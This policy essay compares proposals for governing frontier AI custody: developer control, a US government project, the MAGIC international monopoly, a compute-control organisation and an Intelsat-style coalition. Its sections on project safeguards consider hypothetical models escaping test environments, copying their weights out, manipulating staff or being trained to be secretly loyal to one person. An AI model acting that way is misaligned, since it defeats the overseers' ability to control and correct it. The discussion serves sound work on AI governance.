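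The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal, under which a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before its models passed each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules, and until those exist, each company would be judging its own readiness.

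### Which promises an outsider can enforce

A company can drop most of these commitments whenever it wants. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with models covered by law, including the EU's AI Act. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, sets out OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements and which the company intends to keep revising.

| Commitment | What it rests on | What outsiders can do |
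|---|---|---|
| Limiting Mythos models to chosen partners | Anthropic's decision | US officials can press the company or threaten export controls |
| Showing models to the US government before release | An unpublished voluntary framework | The same |
| No live internet in training, a halt system, reviews before wider use | OpenAI's policy | Very little while the work is going on |
| The training delay and the 14-day wait | Anthropic's policy | Very little while the work is going on |
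| Giving the EU's AI Office documents and access | The AI Act | The AI Office can demand them |
| Following a published safety framework | A California law of 2025 | The state's attorney general can seek fines |

The California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to turning a company's promise into a duty. It lets the attorney general seek a fine of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. But the company writes the framework and may change it, and the fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Anthropic has already dropped security commitments from its safety policy that it thought it could not meet alone.

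### The case for leaving models with their developers

The most obvious argument for custody by the developer is that the people who built a model know best how it fails. In June 2026, Anthropic's engineers had a new filter working in under three weeks. They might have done the same as government employees, but a government would first have to hire them.

Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI halted its most important work without waiting for a law or a vote, and Anthropic withdrew two models from customers within hours of receiving the letter. Glasswing found 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months. An international body would probably not have agreed on its partners in that time.

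A more interesting argument for custody by developers is that it disperses power. When several companies hold frontier models, no single owner can use the best system against everyone else, and a company can refuse a government. According to RUSI, Anthropic had been in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A government that owned the model would not have needed an outside supplier's agreement.

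That episode also shows how much pressure a company may have to withstand. RUSI thinks that without a common standard, each company will negotiate with the government alone, and companies can be made to comply one at a time. Several custodians check one another, but they are less able to check a state with power over all of them.

### The case against

The companies themselves now raise commercial pressure as an objection. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. The pauses so far have been short, at eleven days for OpenAI and at least six weeks for Anthropic. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a developer is being prudent. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale two months after announcing that a model of the same class was too dangerous for general release. It had doubled the number of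 staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, and had always meant to sell such models once they were safe enough, but a company in a hurry for revenue might have released the model on the same date.

Nobody outside the developer has a proper veto. The Commerce Department used export law because Congress had not given it a better tool. The order was too strong because it took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over what may have been a minor flaw. It was also too weak, since it left the weights where they were and its terms would have let Anthropic's American staff keep using and improving the model. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it acts under a law with clear and fair procedures. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that policy was being made through private letters to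 single companies. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest change, in which the department would publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that every developer knew them in advance.

America's allies learned in June that they could lose access overnight for reasons they had no part in judging. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey observe that a private company grants Europe its strongest cyber defences and a foreign government can revoke them, and they therefore urge a joint project among mid-sized economies. RUSI expects more countries to turn to models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If RUSI is right, orders like the one of 12 June will gradually reduce the US influence that made them possible.

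Security is another weakness, because the leading developers appear to be at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A rival state may hope to steal a model. It also has reasons to fear the arrangement, even though private companies are in charge. The NSA collects intelligence from foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and the executive order offers it up to 30 days with a new model before most of the world's defenders can use it. The preview's stated purpose is to improve security, and the order requires protections on how the government uses the models. A Chinese official cannot check that those protections work, but can read a good deal about American AI companies in the press, including their employees' doubts. The official would learn much less about a secret state laboratory.

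## A single AI project run by the US government

Some people want the federal government to replace the competing American developers with one project of its own. The best-known official call for something like this is in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

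The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. To get there, it wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order ahead of a supplier's other work. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole. The recommendation leaves open who would hold the weights and who could stop the work. Its specific measures amount to paying companies to go faster, and a government could adopt all of them without taking custody of an AI system.

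### Centralising by contract

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, might allow a single project that left the companies in private hands. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the President would compel developers to accept government contracts, then use the act's power over the distribution of materials, services and facilities to direct chips and data centres to the project. If the project took enough of the country's compute, nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. She warns that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

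Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that agencies regularly use the act's power to put government orders at the front of the queue, including orders for software, but that its powers to force a contract on a company and to allocate goods are much less certain. He cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

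The act may not allow the government to order a company to build AGI for a central project. Baker doubts that the act can make a company supply something it doesn't normally make, and the regulations let companies refuse such orders unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. An order for access to an existing model would probably survive this objection, but nobody yet sells AGI. The government could reply that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein thinks judges might not accept that, since the Supreme Court has been sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous wording.

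He was writing about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act to override the company's limits on military use. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea within days in favour of the supply-chain-risk designation. As a result, no court had to decide how far the act reaches.

The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let this power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers let the government direct a company's work but give it no clear right to take the model's weights.

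Even these powers are temporary. Most were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. By mid-September the date had moved to December, according to Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would renew the act for five years. It would also limit government control over the general distribution of any material in the civilian market to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. If chips counted as such a material, a compute monopoly under the act could last about 18 months, which might be shorter than the project.

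### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. She interviewed experts about what would make such a project less dangerous, and proposes seven features for it.

| Feature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | To get news of dangerous capabilities from technical staff to leaders, and to protect dissenters |
| Pause protocols | To let junior staff or the President halt a training run |
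| Board oversight | To give a civilian board legal power to refuse risky steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | To check that staff follow the safety rules, and to estimate the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | To track rivals' progress and plan for crises |
| Verification project | To develop ways of checking a future treaty |
| Automated research plan | To limit how much research the project hands over to its own models |

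Technical staff would report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and each time a model's effective compute (its computing power, adjusted for better methods) grew by a set multiple. OpenAI's policy at the time set that multiple at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. Staff would also report immediately if a model showed any ability on a list fixed in advance. The project would set these triggers well below the level at which it had to stop work, so that leaders had some warning.

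Each report would go to the board, to named officials in the executive branch, and to the audit and risk monitoring teams, which would make it hard for a single manager to hide bad news. A worker who thought the project reckless could also file a complaint through a dissent channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews the complaint. Ideally, the panel's members come from outside the worker's chain of command. Someone else could present the case to keep the worker anonymous.

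Several features of the project depend on keeping roles separate. The people who measure risks would not manage them, because managers who want to continue may persuade themselves that the danger is small. The geopolitics division would be separate from the teams building the AI, who could get more funding and faster work by exaggerating Chinese progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their own lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress.

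The plan for automated research would cap how much the project's own models could speed up research. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if the models made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. AI now does much of the leading companies' coding and a growing share of their research, so this cap would probably be one of the first rules people inside the project fought over.

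### A dangerous result, from technician to board

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, a technician who sees a half-trained model trying to break out of its test environment can halt the run by telling one person, the designated point of contact. Senior staff take turns in this job, and whoever holds it stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.

By three o'clock the technician has sent a written justification to the audit and risk monitoring teams. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. More senior people must approve longer pauses, and the board makes the final decision.

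An emergency alert would travel faster than this paperwork. Hastings-Woodhouse bases it on CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, the time it took to get critical intelligence to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to under one. The State Department still runs drills that aim for delivery in under ten minutes. In the version documented in 1979, any government official could write an alert, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it, using an automated system that sent it to every recipient at once and overrode less urgent traffic. The AI version would also have to accept alerts from contractors, who might make up much of the project's staff.

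The improvement would matter if a model had found a way to copy itself out. A one-gigabit line can carry two full copies of a two-terabyte model in nine and a half hours, but less than a quarter of a copy in one hour. However, the CRITIC figures measure only how quickly a message arrived. Officials still had to understand it and act, so the technician's power to stop the run first is worth more than a fast alert.

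The run can restart only if the technical team gives the board a safety case and a supermajority accepts it. If the board refuses and sees no quick solution, the geopolitics division turns to its plan for an American pause. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the government tell China about the pause, offer evidence of the danger if it can, and seek a treaty.

A spy or disgruntled employee among the junior staff could use this power to sabotage the project. She accepts some of that risk and limits it by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. A more cautious version would let staff only request a pause, and the audit or risk team would have to review the request quickly. The President could also order an immediate halt, but only through the point of contact, because a data centre with no outside connections cannot have a remote off switch.

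### What the board could refuse

An act of Congress would give the board its authority. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian members with expertise in catastrophic AI risk, and suggests choosing them much as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board are chosen. The President nominates up to five people to the nuclear board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Unlike the nuclear board's recommendations to the Energy Department, the AI board's recommendations to the project would be binding.

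The board would vote at four points in a model's development:

- before the main training run starts
- after that run, before further training shapes the model's behaviour
- before staff use the model for research or other internal work
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or compute

Passing any of these would take a supermajority. A simple majority would be enough for decisions the board could easily reverse, such as approving a new test.

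Hastings-Woodhouse believes that it may become possible to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it. If so, a board that followed her rules would stop the project, perhaps for years. Her position is consistent, but stopping would be hard to reconcile with a programme that Congress has funded to win a race. The board members, whose successors the President would choose, would face heavy pressure to accept a weaker case.

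The design covers misuse much less thoroughly. The board would rule on technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to the wider policy establishment, which in practice would largely mean the President. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as outside her scope, although she tells the geopolitics division to prepare for a possible coup by people within the project. The board could therefore approve a model as safe to run and have no say if the government used it against domestic opponents.

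### One project or several

The research organisation Forethought addresses that omission in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough note. It considers the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but tentatively guesses that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

The main attraction of a single project is that it could allow more time for safety work. It would have no domestic competitor to hurry it, and it could pool the country's compute to extend the American lead over China. If pooling turned a six-month lead into a twelve-month one, the project could spend an extra six months on safety when models became dangerous. But the gain could disappear if China pooled its own compute in response. Forethought expects China to speed up, and warns that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might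 slow the Americans down. A government that had justified the project as a race would also find it politically difficult to stop.

Forethought believed that regulation could restrain racing between US AI companies without merging their projects. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is in 2026, because the federal government now relies mostly on an unpublished voluntary framework and private letters to companies.

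Centralising could also either help or hurt security. One project would have fewer separate systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought concludes that centralising would probably keep the weights from weaker thieves but might not keep them from China, which would try harder.

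Forethought's guess here also relied on the hopeful assumption that the government could and would secure several projects. The leading developers are still far from RAND's highest security level. A single project might do no better, but the security argument for one is stronger now than when Forethought wrote.

The argument about concentration of power has held up best. A single project could keep its strongest models to itself because it would not need to sell them to keep up with competitors. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing or to discover that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person. Congress could impose checks, but the government could later repeal or ignore them, whereas competition limits companies whether or not their managers want it to. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a sufficiently powerful project from ignoring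 its checks.

Secrecy would make this worse. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public sees those reports with sensitive material removed. For an AGI project, that might mean removing nearly everything of interest. Foreign governments would see even less, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants the United States to prepare for a nuclear-armed rival's threats to strike as the project nears success. Some scholars go further and argue that a national race is self-defeating.

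A single project would also be a single point of failure. One bad decision by its board would commit the whole country, and one successful attack could stop or steal everything. But every additional developer is another chance for a dangerous model to escape, and one company's caution can't make up for another's carelessness. Which risk matters more depends largely on how likely one thinks it is that AI will escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher could accept all their reasoning about power and still prefer a single project that one decision could halt.

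Forethought also sketches a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing. The project would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would end the domestic race in the most dangerous part of the work and leave some competition in the rest. It would also give up part of the security advantage, because many more organizations would hold copies of strong models. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favors a government-led project run by a coalition of democracies, based on a separate argument about what might follow from AGI.

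### The 2026 dispute over public ownership

Public ownership of AI companies became a political issue in 2026, often for reasons that had more to do with wealth than safety. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own 50% of the large AI companies. Senior officials in the Trump administration reportedly held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or part of their profits.

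In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, which is outright state ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, which is government shares or profit-sharing. He objects that both rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that a government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather use broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. This is a good argument against letting officials design products. It is weaker on safety, where the government would mostly be refusing things that a company facing competition has little reason to refuse itself.

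Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He sees this as a matter of sovereignty and the Defense Production Act as the "lever of victory". The act seems poorly suited to seizing companies, since it no longer allows requisition. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes.

Both writers treat ownership as the main question, but owning shares is different from having custody. A shareholder can vote on directors and collect dividends, but does not receive a copy of the weights or the right to enter a data centre and switch off a machine. With exactly half the votes, the government could block some decisions but could not outvote everyone else. Yet in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models without owning any of its shares.

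Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would go further in that direction by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", whoever owned them. Members of both parties introduced the bill after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights? | What could the government order? |
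|---|---|---|
| Half the shares in each company | The company | Nothing directly, though it could vote on directors |
| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | The company | Service ahead of other customers |
| The Homeland Security bill | The company | A shutdown |
| Confiscation | The government | Use or shutdown |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | The project, under government control | A halt at any time, and use once the board had approved the model as safe |

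Owning shares might even make oversight harder. The Pentagon has already taken stakes in important suppliers without ever stating a legal basis, according to *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026). If it did the same with AI companies, the government would have a financial interest in the products it was supposed to police. Under Sanders's proposal, officials who blocked the release of a dangerous model would be giving up half the profit from it.

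## One exclusive world facility with a ban everywhere else

If one country runs a single AI project, its rivals have a reason to start their own. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that such a race is dangerous because the other side might win, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the technology.

One way to avoid the race would be to allow only one project in the world. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international body develop advanced AI and that governments ban everyone else from doing so. Member states would jointly support the body and share the benefits. The design is close to the 1946 plan for atomic energy, but the paper's main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals.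 That treaty had an easier task, because manufacturers could switch to a safer chemical. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence so far for a safer kind of AI.

### How the monopoly would work

The ban would cover any training run above a set amount of computing, which the paper puts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic sums a chip does). An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, manages roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so:

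- 1,000 chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.
- 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>17</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A company with a thousand such chips could therefore have reached the limit in a month. Runs below the limit but above a second, lower threshold could still face audits and reporting rules. Specialised AI, such as software for medical imaging or fraud detection, would not be affected.

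Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit by refusing to host larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, since these companies already track the size of their customers' runs. This method would miss a company or an army with its own data centre, so members would also keep a directory of advanced chips.

Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models slowly, and only after succeeding. If they could not prove a model safe, they would "stop building and wait". The first products would be narrow scientific tools, perhaps for medicine, which MAGIC could give to every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later.

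### What the paper leaves out

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible or what laws it would need. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national bans and build a treaty on them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when a state would want such a ban. This depends on the state's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain everyone is. Under some conditions a moratorium is in a superpower's own interest, although the scope for one currently looks small. This is mildly encouraging for MAGIC, but a state that prefers a ban to a race may still not want to give the only exemption to a body it does not control.

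The paper also proposes no constitution for that body. It calls for ways to abort a training run if the model shows dangerous abilities, but doesn't say who could give the order, how members would vote, or how they would divide the costs.

### The site and the host

The paper calls for a neutral and secure location and gives Singapore as an example, because of its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. Electricity could be a problem there. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes a gigawatt as the scale of a frontier data centre. Running a data centre of that size constantly would take around 15% as much electricity as Singapore now uses.

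The host could also seize the facility. The planners of 1946 sought to protect against this by spreading plants among several countries, but MAGIC gives up that protection by using a single site. A small host would struggle to keep a facility it had seized, because larger states could blockade or invade it, but it would also be too weak to defend the facility against a great power. The paper discusses neither danger.

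It does allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, so that researchers could try different approaches. That would bring back some of the 1946 balance but make security harder.

### Who would work there

MAGIC's staff would work in separate compartments, on machines with no internet connection, and would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would risk prison for leaking secrets and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. The project is a poor example because Soviet spies inside it passed its bomb designs to Moscow.

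MAGIC would choose people for their expertise, but would also weigh security risks, conflicts of interest and the need to include many nationalities. These aims conflict. American and Chinese officials would probably not trust each other's vetting of engineers. If the stricter experts whom RAND consulted are right that only a few dozen people can safely have access to the weights, most member states would have no citizens with access.

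The paper accepts something like this, in which many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research. MAGIC would vet its safety findings before sharing them with researchers from member countries. A method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model, for example, might make that model easier to understand, but applying it to the largest models could make them much more powerful.

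This secrecy weakens one of the best arguments for a joint project. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues that a shared programme would remove the temptation to attack a rival before it gained a decisive lead, but the programme it describes is transparent and under verifiable oversight. Members of MAGIC would check each other's compliance with the ban, but Hausenloy and colleagues describe no comparable way for them to check MAGIC itself. A government could easily suspect that another member was controlling the facility through its staff.

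Some governments might fear MAGIC even if nobody captured it. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could put itself above all the others. An international body with that lead could do the same.

### States that do not sign

Membership would be open to every country. Those that stayed out, or joined and broke the rules, would lose access to advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. They would presumably also lose their share of the benefits.

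An embargo of this kind works slowly because it leaves a country with the chips it already has, and in 2023 most buyers' chips were untracked. Finke considers a case in which a state outside an agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If members discovered the site late, they would have very little time to agree on a response, and export controls are the strongest response the MAGIC paper proposes.

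The members could probably contain a small state that stayed outside and had no chip industry. If China or the United States refused to join, MAGIC would be another competitor in the race rather than a monopoly. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a global project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than a narrower international one and more likely to include China, but less feasible and at risk of deadlock in the Security Council.

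### The objection to an exempt facility

The case for the ban is that nobody knows how to build a very capable AI system safely. If that is true, an international facility's staff don't know either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, says in its *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty that catastrophe is likely if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore exempts no facility.

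The objection makes it hard to choose a threshold. If the limit is so low that everyone is sure crossing it is harmless, states will want to cross it for their own purposes and will resent MAGIC's privilege. If it is high enough that crossing it is dangerous, MAGIC should not cross it either. A total ban may also be easier to defend in public, because no government has to explain why one facility is allowed to do something that endangers everyone.

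Two thresholds would solve part of this problem. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, only an international joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. The laboratory would then have lawful work to do without being allowed to build everything. But its staff would have to recognise the upper limit before they reached it, and AI models often have abilities their developers did not expect.

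### Whether a monopoly can afford to wait

The best reply to the objection is that MAGIC would act differently from the companies because it would have no competitors. A company that stops for a year loses its customers to a competitor, whereas MAGIC could leave a dangerous model unbuilt for as long as the safety research took. This should persuade someone who thinks the main danger comes from haste. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the safety problem may have no solution, although even then a facility that really did wait would do no harm.

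The reply assumes that the ban keeps everyone else away for long enough. Finke points out that a limit on computing does not stop progress, because data and methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result had kept halving about every eight months after MAGIC's publication in October 2023:

- 38 months to December 2026 ÷ 8 = 4.75 halvings, a reduction of about 27 times.
- 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 27 = about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

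Thirty-seven of the 2023 chips, which fit in five servers, could do that much in a month. MAGIC proposes to keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to police ordinary universities and businesses. A system far more capable than those of 2023 would initially need more computing, so the ban would prevent it for longer, though nobody knows how much longer.

If MAGIC built a dangerous system, a limit on training would no longer be enough, because a thief could run a stolen copy without training anything. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a similar ban and concludes that, once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, governments would also have to monitor the running of models, even on small clusters of chips if those clusters could run such systems.

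Impatience inside MAGIC is another threat. States would have joined partly for the promised cures and economic growth, and the staff would be ambitious researchers whose contracts barred them from doing similar work elsewhere. MAGIC would also judge its own safety proofs. Finke expects that groups with money at stake would try hard to meet any formal condition for lifting a limit, whatever its purpose. None of the nuclear arms, biological weapons and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke proposes that a separate new organisation set the conditions after a fixed period, and that states be allowed to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. On those terms, MAGIC could wait only about as long as its most impatient powerful member was willing to.

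Countries could also gain time without a monopoly. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly, perhaps over a decade. This would be harder to police than a single site, but no single body would hold all the power.

A monopoly could probably wait longer than a company, but its ability to wait would depend mostly on the ban. If the ban is strong enough to let it wait for decades, the world is nearly as safe without the facility. MAGIC adds a place to study large models and a promise of future benefits, which might persuade reluctant states to accept the ban.

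### What Miotti advocates now

At least one of MAGIC's authors, Miotti, has gradually moved towards a ban with no exemption. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan that he helped to write, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years, build stable international institutions, and only then work towards powerful AI under human control. It still includes a joint research body, GUARD, which one reader compared to an international Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors.

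*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls an international prohibition "the only solution" and mentions no exempt facility. Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, sees no technical method in sight for controlling AI vastly more capable than people. Under the proposal, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and seek an agreement with other countries. Members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. Miotti also warns that within a few years the computing needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor, which would defeat MAGIC as well. Hausenloy and Dennis did not co-write the essay, so it shows only Miotti's view.

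### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, keeps joint development but gives member states the means to stop it. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) to hold most of the world's frontier compute. The strategy also borrows from MAIM, a proposed deterrent in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

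| | MAGIC | Multi-Sovereign strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the system, and where? | One body, at a single neutral site such as Singapore | The IOCCR, at one or a few remote sites, starting with existing data centres |
| Who can order its use or shutdown? | The paper names nobody | The IOCCR for approved uses; a large minority of states can force a pause |
| What prevents theft and escape? | Isolation from the internet and strict control of staff | Secure sites, monitoring of everything the AI does outside, and remote off-switches |
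| How can outsiders check? | Members verify the ban; the paper has no check on MAGIC itself | Members track chips and national authorities oversee the IOCCR |
| What would a rival fear? | Seizure by the host or secret control by another member | A shutdown by hostile members or a missile strike |

The two plans treat danger differently in their choice of site. The MAGIC plan calls for a building that nobody can break into. The IOCCR's data centres would be far from cities so that a state could bomb them, as a last resort, without killing many people, which makes Singapore one of the worst places for them.

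The IOCCR would start with a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s to run their coal and steel industries together. A parliament could dismiss the executive, and governments would check it on important decisions. Mild penalties, such as withdrawing the best models from an offender, would need fewer votes than cutting off its general computing power. Later, members' compute quotas would give more weight to population and need.

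About 30% of members, an illustrative figure, could together switch off computing equipment. The threshold is meant to be low enough that a majority can't protect a dangerous project, but high enough that a few states can't order a shutdown alone. It would require 15 members out of 50, but only three out of ten. A bloc could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute, and hackers could target every remote switch.

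The two plans differ most in enforcement. MAGIC depends on national law, cloud companies and chip embargoes. Under the newer plan, states could move from market restrictions to cyberattacks, sabotage and finally missile strikes, even against the IOCCR if someone captured it. They could make the same threats against countries that refused to cooperate. This gives holdouts a stronger reason to join than MAGIC does, but only states with suitable weapons could launch the missile strikes, and a mistaken strike might start the war the plan is meant to prevent. The proposal's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

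The author hopes France, Britain and the European Union will start the coalition, and argues that fear could make governments act fast. The European Coal and Steel Community took 27 months to go from its announcement in May 1950 to working institutions in August 1952. Neither superpower was a member, though, and the IOCCR would need the United States to give up a lead that many Americans believe it has.

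## A US-led treaty coalition with weighted votes and divided keys

In January 2026 Forethought proposed a coalition that would let the United States keep its lead and most of the control, but give its allies some ways to say no. It called the new body "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. Nine countries would found the project, and the United States would own just over half of it. To limit US control, the other founders would rely on a special majority for major decisions, a divided encryption key, and switches that could shut down the data centres.

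Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The proposal defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than people can.

### How the project would work

Five of the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply products essential to chipmaking. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to leave open the chance of China joining. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name "Chinese Taipei". Shares would also be open to other governments and to companies worth more than $1 trillion.

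The project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise carry out. It would own the resulting models and eventually build superintelligence. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought accepts that this spending would bring AGI sooner, but thinks a lead big enough to let the project pause at dangerous moments would justify this.

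Members would need the project's permission for any other training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That is a thousand times MAGIC's limit, or about what a million of the leading chips of 2023 could do in a month. Members would also have to let inspectors check that the model being trained was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. This condition would be awkward for today's companies, which already use their models to automate AI research.

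Countries that stayed outside the coalition but stopped frontier training would be "in good standing". They would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

### How the satellite organisation began

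After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American leaders wanted a quick success in space, and the United States was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy proposed a worldwide system at the United Nations in September 1961. The following year Congress created COMSAT to build the system with other countries. COMSAT was a private company, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

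The United States had the money and technology to build a satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the country chose to work with partners mainly for political reasons. Officials wanted to win over developing countries, and a system imposed by Washington would not have done that. They also expected that the telephone company AT&T, if left to itself, would build a network mainly for rich countries.

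At first the US government thought COMSAT might sign a series of separate deals. *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025) reports that European governments instead negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The parties signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress created COMSAT. They saved time by leaving out the United Nations and postponing the permanent rules.

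The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. Those shares followed forecasts of telephone traffic, which favoured the United States, partly because they included long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. The United States had 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

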